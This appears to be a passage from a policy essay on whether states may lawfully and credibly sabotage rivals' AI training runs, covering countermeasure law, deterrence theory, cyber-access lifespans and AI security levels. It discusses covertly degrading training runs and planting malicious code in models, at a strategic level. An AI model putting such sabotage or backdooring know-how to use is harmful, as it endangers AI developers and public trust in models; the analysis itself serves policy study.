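The Commission lets a state take urgent measures to preserve its rights without first announcing them or offering to negotiate. It had in mind cases such as freezing assets before their owner can move them. B could argue that a warning would let A's engineers find and close B's access to the site. But B would still have to demand first that A obey the agreement, because the exception does not cover that step.

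Britain is more permissive. Its official position, reproduced in the Cyber Policy Portal, is that a state does not always have to give notice, or even demand compliance, before taking countermeasures. Britain suggests that notice may be unnecessary when a countermeasure depends on covert cyber capabilities.

B must also follow any dispute procedure it has agreed with A. MIRI's draft gives a party accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to provide clarification. If the Executive Council then calls for an inspection, that party must open the site within 24 hours. B could hardly claim on day 10 of a 90-day run that it had no time for this, though it might on day 85. B would also have a stronger excuse for skipping the procedure if A sat on the council and could block the inspection.

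Even the British view does not clearly allow B to stay silent afterwards. A countermeasure is supposed to induce A to comply, which it cannot do if A thinks the failure was accidental. B may be able to keep its methods secret, but it probably has to tell A why the network is down and what A must do to have it restored. Degradation that A is never meant to discover therefore doesn't work as a countermeasure, however serious A's breach.

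The two-week halt meets the reversibility condition fairly well. When the network returns, A's engineers can reload their last checkpoint. They cannot recover the lost time, but the Commission accepts that some effects are irreversible. It also warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment, which would be a problem if B had ruined the firmware or erased every checkpoint. B could argue that A had no right to those weights and would have to delete them anyway to comply with the agreement. That argument is reasonable if the breach is certain, but B could not restore the weights if it turned out to be wrong about the breach.

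Gradual corruption is an intermediate case. B could undo some of the harm by telling A when the corruption began, provided A still had a clean checkpoint from before then.

### Allies and states outside the agreement

Only an injured state has a clear right to take countermeasures. B is probably an injured state, even though A's run has done it no direct damage. Under the Commission's articles, a breach can injure every party to a treaty if it radically changes all their positions, and disarmament treaties are a standard example. A ban on large training runs is similar, since each country holds back only because the others do. A minor breach, such as declaring a few chips late, probably would not injure every party.

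B might lack the skill to disable the site and ask C, an ally that never joined the agreement, to do it. The Commission found state practice on such third-party action "limited and rather embryonic" and left open whether it is lawful. It cited cases such as the American trade embargo on Uganda in 1978 and European bans on Yugoslav flights in 1998, none of which involved sabotage. Braverman encouraged states to consider how the law could accommodate requests for collective help, because some countries cannot respond to cyber operations alone. If the law does not allow such help, a small country might have the right to halt a great power's forbidden training run but no means of doing so.

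Sabotage is harder to justify legally against a country that never signed the agreement, though its computers may be easier to attack. The country never promised to avoid large training runs, so starting one is not a breach that could justify a countermeasure. It also remains free to decide whether to conduct them, which strengthens its claim that sabotage is an unlawful intervention.

MIRI's draft nonetheless applies Protective Actions to non-parties, including countries that have withdrawn. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, which followed its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, not the treaty's members on their own authority. The draft has a stronger legal basis for action against a country that is still withdrawing. That country must give 12 months' notice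 and, during that time, give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Failing to do so would be a breach, and the other parties could take countermeasures.

### Necessity

A state can plead necessity even if its target has done nothing wrong, which makes the plea attractive against non-parties. Under the Commission's articles, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of another state or of the international community. A state that helped create the situation cannot use the plea, and a state whose plea succeeds may still owe compensation.

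The best-known example is probably the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil after other methods had failed, and no government protested. But the oil was already spilling, whereas a superintelligence would be a danger nobody had yet seen.

In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice said that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Scientists can disagree to some extent, but a mere possibility of harm is not enough. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. That is a strong reason for a government to worry but far from certainty. The saboteur would also have to show that no lawful alternative existed, even a slower or more expensive one.

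The rule that a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger could be the biggest obstacle for the United States and China. Both have companies racing to build more capable AI, so both have arguably helped create that danger. A country with no frontier AI projects could plead necessity more convincingly but would probably be less able to carry out the sabotage.

### What the Security Council could order

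Article 41 of the UN Charter allows the Security Council to order measures short of armed force once it has found a threat to the peace. The Charter's examples include cutting economic relations and interrupting postal, telegraphic, radio and other communications. Disconnecting a training cluster from outside networks would fit these examples quite well. Corrupting a model inside the cluster would go further than the examples, which involve cutting a country's links with the world, not tampering with its equipment. The list is not exhaustive, though, so the Council could probably order such an operation if it stayed below the level of force.

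Such an order would solve the problem of non-parties, since Council decisions bind every UN member. It would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Council could therefore act against a smaller country if those five agreed, but not against the United States or China, the two leading AI powers. The target's engineers would also learn from a public resolution to expect an intrusion, which may be a good reason for the Council to start by cutting off the country's chip imports.

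## Whether a deniable attack can back a credible threat

To coerce a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI project, a government has to make the threat believable and say what the rival must do to avoid the attack. But the threat also gives the rival's engineers a reason to look for intruders, and secret access to a training cluster usually works only while the rival doesn't know about it. The most promising solution is probably to show the rival's leaders part of the access in private. The government could then still deny everything in public, though not to those leaders.

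### Why cyber threats are hard to prove

Nuclear weapons deter partly because governments can show them off. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square and let satellites observe its bases because an enemy that had counted the missiles still couldn't stop all of them. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that cyber operations are almost the opposite. An attacker who reveals enough detail to prove that it could do serious harm also reveals enough for the target to prevent it, while a threat with less detail sounds like a bluff.

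Once a target hears about a weakness, it can't credibly promise not to fix it. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. Japan was in a similar position before Pearl Harbor. If it had warned the United States what its navy could do there, the Americans could have dispersed their fleet. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are much better suited to "winning than warning".

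They allow some exceptions. A reputation for skilled hacking may make rivals more cautious, although it doesn't prove that a government can get into a particular cluster. The target also can't repair some weaknesses quickly enough, such as devices planted deep inside its hardware. Ransomware gangs manage to extort money because they attack first and then charge to undo the damage, which works when paying is cheaper than reinstalling the system. A state could likewise shut down a training cluster and offer to restore it in return for inspections, but the rival might prefer to spend a few weeks rebuilding its software.

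Credibility is only one of the four principles of coercion that Passchier (2020) lists, along with costs and benefits, communication and reassurance. *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) applies each to cyber operations. Reassurance means convincing the rival that the attack will not come if it complies. Secret access makes this harder, since the rival can't check that the intruder has left. If a permitted project later failed by accident, the rival might conclude that the attacker had broken its word.

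### Which secrets an attacker can afford to reveal

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but it deters nobody because the Soviets have kept it secret. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) argues that many modern weapons also fail to deter while they are secret, but would stop working if the enemy knew about them. It still argues that governments should sometimes reveal such weapons.

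International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021) is a podcast about a later article by the two political scientists. On the podcast, Long said that a government deciding whether to reveal a capability should consider whether it has other ways to achieve the same effect and how quickly the adversary could fix the weakness. It should hide a unique method that the adversary could easily counter, but it can more safely reveal one of several methods if the adversary would need years to respond.

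His main example is American tracking of Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States kept this ability secret because it had no substitute and expected the Soviets could counter it. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the Soviets built longer-range missiles so that their submarines could stay close to home. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of the ability and discussed it quite openly in Congress, because it had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines even if they knew why they needed them.

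By this reasoning, a saboteur should never reveal that it has stolen a password to a cluster's management system, since the company could change the password in minutes. A flaw in the hardware of 100,000 chips would be a better basis for a threat, because the company might need months to replace them. But few attackers would have several such flaws, so most would be reluctant to reveal one.

Long also warns that revealing a weapon during a crisis achieves little unless the government can make its gains last. Otherwise the adversary can back down, repair its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later. This problem is serious with AI because a company that suspends a training run still has its chips and its latest checkpoint, and can resume once its engineers have removed the intruder. A saboteur would therefore need to demand something harder to reverse, such as moving the chips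 to an inspected site.

Another option is to show what a weapon does but hide how it works. Green and Long believe the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that the technology was effective but fed them false details about it. Holmes makes a similar suggestion in *Article Review 145* (2020), which reviews their later article. A saboteur might stop a cluster for ten minutes at a time announced in advance. That would be very convincing, but it would also give the company's engineers a recent, precisely timed intrusion to investigate.

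### Claiming an attack in private

Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, think that an attacker nearly always has to hide its preparations but can choose afterwards whether to admit responsibility. An attacker that wants the victim to change its policy has reason to claim the attack, because doing so helps show that it could carry out another. If it needs nothing from the victim, it does best to stay silent.

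The attacker can claim responsibility publicly or only to the victim. A public claim also impresses other countries, but it puts the victim's leaders under pressure to retaliate. They can give way without seeming weak if the claim is private. For example, the attacker could secretly spoil a training run, then tell the rival's government that it was responsible and what it wants. By then it would have shown what it can do, even if the rival fixes the weakness it used. It would still have to convince the rival that it has another way in.

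Austin Carson's historical research gives some reason to think governments would keep such a secret. In *Secret wars*, he finds that major powers almost always detect each other's covert interventions in wars and often say nothing. For example, American leaders concealed clashes with Soviet pilots during the Korean War. In an interview with E-International Relations, *Austin Carson* (2019), he explains that exposing the other side would strengthen domestic hawks and make the war harder to limit. An operation can therefore be deniable in public even though both governments know about it.

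It is doubtful how far Carson's theory applies to AI sabotage. He limits it to wars that might grow into larger ones, and says that secrecy in peacetime covert action often has other causes. Gartzke and Lindsay add that a secret bombing campaign or secret arms shipments to rebels can send a private message because exposure does not stop the planes or disarm the rebels, whereas exposing a cyber operation may end it. Keeping a sabotaged training run secret would also require the cooperation of a private company and many of its engineers, some of whom might talk to reporters. If the secrecy does hold, Carson warns that governments that expect their rivals to stay silent may intervene more often.

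Nobody can say how often private cyber threats work. Poznansky and Perkoski point out that a victim that gives in quietly has good reason to pretend it doesn't know who attacked it. In UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, Perkoski said it could take another 30 or 40 years to learn what governments are really doing. The public record may therefore overstate how often cyber coercion fails.

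In one well-known case, coercion partly succeeded without any admission of responsibility. Hackers stole data from Sony Pictures and threatened reprisals if it released a comedy about assassinating North Korea's leader. North Korea denied involvement, but Poznansky and Perkoski think the threat partly succeeded because Sony knew the hackers had its data. Sony couldn't get the secrets back by improving its security. A state that had stolen a rival's model weights could similarly threaten to publish them. Publishing them would wipe out much of the rival's lead, but it would also give everyone the model, so it would make little sense for a government that feared the model itself.

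### A worked example of a threat

Suppose a rival is deciding whether to continue a forbidden training run. Continuing gains it 3, in arbitrary units, and successful sabotage would take away 10. If it stops, it gains and loses nothing. If it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is *p*, it expects 3 − 10*p* from continuing, so it will stop only if *p* is above 30 percent.

For the rival, the chance that a threatened attack would succeed is the probability that the attacker has access, multiplied by the probability that an attack using that access would work. Revealing the access raises the first probability but lowers the second.

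| Attacker's choice | Belief in access | Chance of success, given access | Overall chance | Expected result of continuing | Rival's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all access | 20% | 80% | 16% | +1.4 | Continue |
| Reveal all access | 100% | 25% | 25% | +0.5 | Continue |
| Reveal one access and keep others | 60% | 60% | 36% | −0.6 | Stop |

The third choice follows *Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016), which proposes that the attacker privately tell the target about one weakness the target had not discovered, perhaps with directions to the faulty code. The target can then judge how good the attacker's remaining methods might be. Giving up a valuable weakness also shows determination, and giving up a particularly valuable one shows that the attacker cares a great deal about the dispute.

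The percentages are invented, and fairly small changes would reverse the result. The example assumes that the rival keeps its gain of 3 even if the sabotage succeeds. If sabotage also wiped out that gain, the threshold would fall to about 23 percent, and revealing everything would be just enough to deter the rival. The example also assumes that the attacker will certainly act. If the rival thought there was a one-in-four chance that the attacker would not act, the 36 percent would fall to 27 percent and the rival would continue.

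The rival may also lose by stopping, especially if the attacker's own companies keep racing. *Against racing to AGI* presents the view of people who favor racing as a simple game in which a country that holds back alone does worst. If the rival expected to lose 2 by stopping, the threshold would rise to 50 percent, and none of the three choices would work. Delaney, whose estimates appear below, therefore thinks the United States would be more willing to slow down if China agreed to do the same.

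The most important factor is how much the rival values continuing. If it valued continuing at 8, it would stop only if it thought successful sabotage was more than 80 percent likely. If it valued continuing at more than 10, even certain sabotage would not deter it. Neuman and Poznansky expect cyber threats to win only lesser concessions, and note that the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout. A government that thought superintelligence would decide who dominates the world would probably see giving it up as closer to giving up Hawaii than to making a lesser concession.

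Neuman and Poznansky acknowledge other risks. The target may misunderstand the message, and when it fixes one weakness, it may close off others that rely on the same way in. An AI company that learned of one intruder would presumably search its whole cluster, so the attacker might lose more than it planned to give up. The search could also delay the project by some days, which would be a small benefit to the attacker.

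### The dispute over MAIM

MAIM, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, raises similar problems. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features of nuclear deterrence that they think MAIM lacks or may lack, including clear red lines, visible threats and reliable retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the comparison is misleading because MAIM depends on disrupting a dangerous project before it succeeds, much as the United States has tried to prevent an Iranian bomb, rather than on retaliating afterwards.

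**Red lines.** Wildeford and Delaney say that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that AI will take over research gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of recursion and superintelligence, and that governments could agree on earlier lines once they had ways to verify them.

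Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly what would provoke one. But this threat is ambiguous only about when the United States would act, not about whether it has the weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay similarly argue that vague American warnings about cyberattacks get their credibility from other kinds of military power. A state that threatened sabotage with secret cyber tools would be vague about both its red line and its ability to act. The example is also weak evidence that the American threat works, since rivals may have had other reasons not to cause a blackout in the United States.

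*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) warns that spies could count a rival's chips and data centers and still misjudge its progress. The United States might see chips meant for a national cloud service and mistake them for a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss an important new algorithm. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warn that poor intelligence could also prompt a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that the inspections they recommend would reduce them.

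MIRI finds this circular because states would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja partly avoid the problem by starting with espionage, which they consider easy because security at most AI companies is lax. Espionage might be enough for today's large commercial projects, but it would be less reliable against a secret government project, which is the kind rivals would presumably fear most.

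**Failed attacks.** Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would succeed often enough to deter anyone, because companies can rebuild data centers or move a training run elsewhere. MIRI expects sabotage mostly to cause delay. In the tabletop exercises it describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. MIRI calls this a limited sample, but reports no game in which attacks, even missile strikes, stopped AI development altogether.

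Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if the rival keeps racing. Threats may push the rival towards safer methods, and protecting its data centers will use up money it could have spent on research. If it also refuses to negotiate, other states will know that it is hostile and can consider stronger measures. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a whole, but a much weaker defense of cyber sabotage as an alternative to bombing. If sabotage fails, the threat depends on stronger measures such as bombing, which has credibility problems of its own.

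The RAND researchers think that halting a project would have "essentially the same costs" as losing it to sabotage, according to a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. In the worked example, sabotage was much worse for the rival than stopping. But if sabotage only destroyed a project that the rival would otherwise have had to abandon, the rival might as well carry on and hope the attack failed, since it would risk little more than the money it spent in the meantime. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that threats still shape a rival's methods, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. MIRI concludes that the attacker would probably have to threaten assets unrelated to AI, which would make escalation more likely.

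The targeted state can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney note that an official American review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, which might deter China from sabotaging an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and remark that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments already hack each other routinely, so they may need less persuading to use cyber sabotage than missiles. They are more likely to struggle to prove that the sabotage would work.

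Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who is responsible. A general fear of sabotage can have this effect, but a government can hardly negotiate inspections with somebody it can't identify.

### Delaney's estimates

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* later reviewed the debate and estimated how likely MAIM is to happen. He assumes that the United States leads in AI and China is the saboteur, though he thinks the same logic applies to other pairs of rivals.

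| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
| All three are true | About 25% |

These estimates are one researcher's judgments, and the total is sensitive to them. It would be 39 percent if each estimate were ten percentage points higher and 15 percent if each were ten points lower. The attacks he considers range from hacking to assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear weapons, so his figures don't measure the prospects of cyber sabotage alone, though he thinks cyberattacks are the most likely of these.

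Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, but it is better read as the chance that attacks succeed in coercing the United States. His second claim already includes a delay of that length, and the chance that his first two claims are both true is 42 percent. The 25 percent also requires the third claim, that the United States gives way. It leaves out the case in which China's threat is so convincing that China never has to attack, which would be the best result for MAIM.

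### Delay without a threat

A government that only wants to delay a rival's project can ignore most of these difficulties. In the worked example, it would do best to hide all its access, since a hidden attack succeeds 80 percent of the time. Revealing one access works best for coercion, but it lowers an attack's chance of success to 60 percent.

Delaney also suggests that China could plant malicious code in American training runs, or claim to have done so, to stop the United States from trusting its own models. Even if American officials thought the claim was probably a bluff, they might insist on a long investigation before letting the armed forces use the model. Such claims would work only while they remained plausible, and the model's developer would get better at checking them each time.

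Delay doesn't stop the rival from wanting to finish the project, so the saboteur has to keep finding new ways in as it loses access when the rival changes its systems. The saboteur could start with secret sabotage and claim responsibility privately only if the rival found the intrusion or the delays stopped working. Threatening first and sabotaging secretly later would be much harder, because the rival would suspect sabotage the next time a training run went wrong.

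## How long access to a target lasts

Secret access to a rival's computers may stop working within weeks, whereas a missile built this year will probably still work in ten years. The rival can even cut off the access by accident, with a routine software update. Some exploitable flaws stay unknown for years, but an attack on a training cluster depends on several things lasting at once. A simple mathematical model suggests that a state with short-lived access should use it early, even when little is at stake. Short-lived access therefore suits a state that wants to delay a rival quietly, but not one that wants to hold a threat in reserve until the rival comes close to superintelligence.

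### Why access expires

Smeets (2018) argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons can do harm for a shorter time than other weapons. How long one lasts depends partly on the flaw it exploits, the access it needs and the payload that does the damage, and partly on who the attacker and defender are.

Each of these parts can fail separately. A software maker may find the flaw and release a patch to fix it. An employee may change a stolen password, or the company may replace the machine where the intruder was hiding. The payload can also go out of date, as Stuxnet's pressure attack would have if Iran had made modest changes to its valves.

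An attacker who has broken in and is waiting quietly can still be discovered. *The 4th in the 5th*, a blog post by the security company Recorded Future, points out that time favors the attacker before a break-in, because one weak computer is enough to get in, but favors the defender afterwards, because one clue may be enough to uncover the whole intrusion.

An attacker can sometimes use a cyberweapon more than once. According to *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, the attacker can strike again until the victim has detected the attack, found the flaw, and written and installed a patch. Baiardi and Sammartino, in *Cyber Warfare*, think that people who call cyberweapons fragile pay too much attention to the payload, because an attacker that can still communicate with its weapon can replace the outdated parts. This is a fair point, but it would apply less inside a cluster with no outside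 connection.

Smeets concludes that the short lifespan of cyberweapons benefits great powers, presumably because they have the resources to keep replacing weapons that stop working. He also thinks it may help explain why states use cyberweapons much less than espionage tools.

### How long unknown flaws survive

A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not know about. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the research organization RAND, provides the best-known data, covering more than 200 zero-days. Their average life expectancy was 6.9 years (SiliconANGLE, 2017), but a quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. Outsiders found only about 5.7 percent of a given stockpile within a year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. A flaw therefore has a roughly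 83 to 94 percent chance of surviving another year, depending on which of these figures is used.

Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, gave Motherboard a shorter estimate, with an average life closer to one year and a maximum of about three. If flaws disappeared at a steady rate and lasted a year on average, only 37 percent would survive a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also warns that RAND's collection was small and possibly unrepresentative. RAND measured how often flaws became public, but not how often rival intelligence agencies found them in secret. A government that found a flaw could fix it in its own AI clusters without telling anyone.

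An operation that needs several flaws at once is more likely to lose access than one that needs a single flaw. Stuxnet used four zero-days, according to *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014). If an attack needed four flaws, and each independently had the optimistic 87 percent chance of lasting the year, the chance that all four lasted would be only 57 percent. The attacker's passwords and hiding places would have to last too.

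### When to use access that may not last

Axelrod and Iliev built a model of this decision. Each year, the attacker sees how much it could gain by using its capability now. It knows how likely various gains are in later years, but not when a large one will come. The model has four quantities:

- **Persistence (*P*)** is the chance that the capability will still work next year if the attacker does not use it.
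- **Stealth (*S*)** is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does use it.
- **The discount factor (*w*)** is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today.
- **Value (*V*)** is what the capability is worth to its owner, counting all its possible future uses.

If the attacker acts when the stakes are *s*, it gains *s* now and has a chance *S* of still owning something worth *V* next year. The total is *s* + *wSV*. If it waits, it gains nothing now but has the better chance *P*, which is worth *wPV*. It should therefore act when the stakes exceed a threshold:

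*T* = *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The threshold is the future value the attacker expects to lose by acting now. Axelrod and Iliev find the best threshold by comparing several in a table, but the formula follows from their equation and agrees with their results. In one example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, *P* is 0.8, *S* is 0.4 and *w* is 0.9. Under the best policy, the capability is worth 5.77, so the threshold is 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.4) × 5.77, or about 2.1. The attacker should therefore wait when the stakes are 1 or 2 and act when they are 3 or more, as their table also shows.

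Now suppose that the stakes can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The attacker acts in a share 1 − *T* of the years in which it has the capability, and gains (1 + *T*)/2 on average when it does. Putting this into the model gives *V* = (1 + *T*²) / 2(1 − *wS*), which one can solve together with the formula for *T*. With *w* at 0.9, the results are:

| Persistence | Stealth | Threshold | Value | Chance that unused access lasts five years |
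|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.04 | 59% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 59% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 8% |

When stealth is 0.5, cutting persistence from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the threshold by more than three-quarters but the value by only about 12 percent. Short-lived access is therefore still useful to a saboteur willing to act early and over small matters, but much less useful as a standing threat, because the attacker will probably have lost it by the time it is needed most.

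In the last two rows, the defender discovers the attack at once, as might happen if the attacker openly shut down a cluster. The attacker can then use its access only once, so it should save that access for higher stakes. Quietly degrading training runs needs less justification, so a government following the model would do it more readily.

The model leaves out any benefit from holding access without using it. If the threat of an attack restrained the rival, the attacker would have another reason to wait, and its threshold for attacking would rise. But a rival that knows about the threat will also search for the intruder, which lowers persistence.

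Axelrod and Iliev's case studies are only a weak test of the model. They say that Stuxnet had low persistence and good stealth, and that its makers used it as soon as possible, as the model predicts. But they also judge that the stakes were very high, which would have justified early use anyway. Their most useful example for a standing threat is China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but then Japan, the United States and others invested in other sources of supply. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved its leverage for something more important. If they are right, governments don't always follow the model.

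### Access to a changing AI project

AI developers replace chips, rewrite training software and build new clusters within months, so a saboteur may lose access even if nobody is looking for the intrusion. This turnover matters much more for a threat that has to cover several generations of clusters than for an attack on a training run that has already started. If the risk of losing access is constant, access with a 60 percent chance of lasting a year has about an 88 percent chance of lasting through a 90-day run.

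Axelrod and Iliev assume that the stakes vary randomly from year to year, but in an AI race, a government that fears superintelligence expects them to rise as its rival gets closer to building it. Suppose the government can use its access only once. With persistence at 0.9, waiting a year makes sense if the stakes will grow by more than 23 percent. With persistence at 0.6, they would have to grow by more than 85 percent. A government might well expect growth that fast and wait, but it would then run a large risk of having no access when it decided to act.

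An attacker can keep replacing its access instead of relying on one prized method. Lawfare draws a similar lesson from the war in Ukraine, where defenders adapted to their attackers and a steady pace of operations mattered more than the quality of any one operation. For AI sabotage, this would mean paying a permanent staff to follow every change in the rival's clusters.

### RAND's five security levels

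A saboteur will also lose access sooner if AI companies improve their security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels (SLs) according to which attackers a system at each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
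| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which is not meant to stop foreign states. According to the same article, an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day its limited release began.

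RAND designed the security levels to prevent theft of model weights rather than sabotage, and the two aims can conflict. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the system running. For example, staff would not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. A cluster built this way would be harder to sabotage but might take longer to recover from a successful attack.

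The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, has since broadened the aim to include the integrity and availability of models in its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force wants AI companies to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to activate it within six months of deciding to. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to prepare.

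Under the draft, the training network would have no connection to outside networks, and machines that handle the most sensitive weights would run only code that the company had tested and digitally signed. This would make it much harder for an intruder to get in and to update malware afterwards. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious training data made by a sophisticated attacker. They also doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

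IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national program to reach SL5, explicitly to protect AI from sabotage as well as theft. IFP says no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state, and that building full-scale ones would cost tens of billions of dollars. The SL5 Task Force predicts in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, without a change of course, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before any company reaches SL5. Saboteurs might therefore still have access when rivals are most worried.

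Some useful knowledge will remain exposed even if the clusters are secure. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that technical know-how is spread across code, documents and people, and that someone can reveal some of it in a short conversation. A saboteur could use this knowledge to prepare an attack but would still need access to carry it out.

### If only air strikes remain

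Better security could leave deterrence dependent on missiles alone, a danger that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raised in *Against racing to AGI*. They add that security need not shut out every rival to have this effect. A single frightened state without the skill to hack its rival might see few alternatives to an air strike. It might also bomb the wrong data center, especially if its rival had started hiding its work.

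This is a serious objection to relying on sabotage, but it may overestimate what SL5 can do. RAND defines SL5 as a level that could "plausibly" stop most top-priority operations. Some experts it interviewed thought no system could ever seriously hinder the attackers behind such operations. A state could also still target the power grid, though the Ukrainian blackouts showed the limits of doing so.

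The period before the new defenses start working may be more dangerous. A saboteur that learned a rival had begun the six-month switch to SL5 would expect to lose most of its access soon. If persistence fell to 0.2 and stealth to 0.1, the threshold in the example above would be only about 0.05. The saboteur would then have reason to attack almost at once, before it had any evidence that the project was dangerous. A company could try to keep the date secret, but secure buildings and special hardware would be harder to hide.

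### What AI does to the life of a software flaw

Axelrod and Iliev's reasoning about the growing market for zero-days also applies to AI that searches for flaws. The more people look for flaws, the sooner somebody else finds the one an attacker is keeping. The flaw's persistence falls, which lowers the threshold for using it, so the attacker acts sooner. Gaycken and Lindner (2012) proposed that governments take advantage of this by paying for a continuous mass search for zero-days, which would make sophisticated attacks expensive and uncertain enough to deter attackers. AI could make such a search much cheaper.

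Defenders now have better tools. In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.4 Cyber, a model with extra hacking skill and fewer restrictions, followed three weeks later by GPT-5.5 Cyber. It is offering both to vetted defenders, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that AI will be especially good at finding flaws and intruders, and that it will help the largest organizations most because they have the most data to learn from. A frontier AI company should benefit more than most, since it can use its newest models on its own code before anyone else has them.

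Attackers have become faster too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. This figure does not measure how long a flaw stays unknown, so it does not directly show that persistence has changed. It is also not comparable with RAND's older data, in which the median time to develop a working exploit was already 22 days, according to Federal Times. But it means that attackers can often act before their victims install a patch. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30 percent of disclosed flaws remained unpatched after a month.

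On December 1, 2026, Microsoft described an AI-assisted attack on an internet provider that took only a few hours (Geller, 2026, *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms*). It also described seven other attacks that probably used AI, on targets including governments and railroads. These targets were presumably easier to break into than a frontier training cluster, so the attacks are weak evidence about how quickly a state could break into one.

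AI's overall effect on how long access lasts is still uncertain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI might change cyber conflict, some of which would help attackers and some of which would hinder them. No public study seems to have repeated RAND's measurements for flaws in 2026. AI probably shortens the time that any one way into a well-defended cluster stays open, but also makes it easier for a skilled attacker to find another.

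Both changes favor early use in the model. Suppose that whenever an attacker ends a year without working access, it has a 50 percent chance of finding a replacement in time for the next year. With persistence at 0.9 and stealth at 0.5, the attacker's threshold for acting falls from 0.37 to about 0.12, because it has much less to lose by using its access.

Replacement also makes a standing threat more practical. With persistence at 0.6, it raises the chance of having some access next year from 60 to 80 percent. A state that could replace its access this reliably might threaten a rival for years without depending on any single flaw. But the rival would have to believe the state could keep finding new ways in, even as the rival's AI closed the old ones.

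## Access planted in peacetime as a source of leverage

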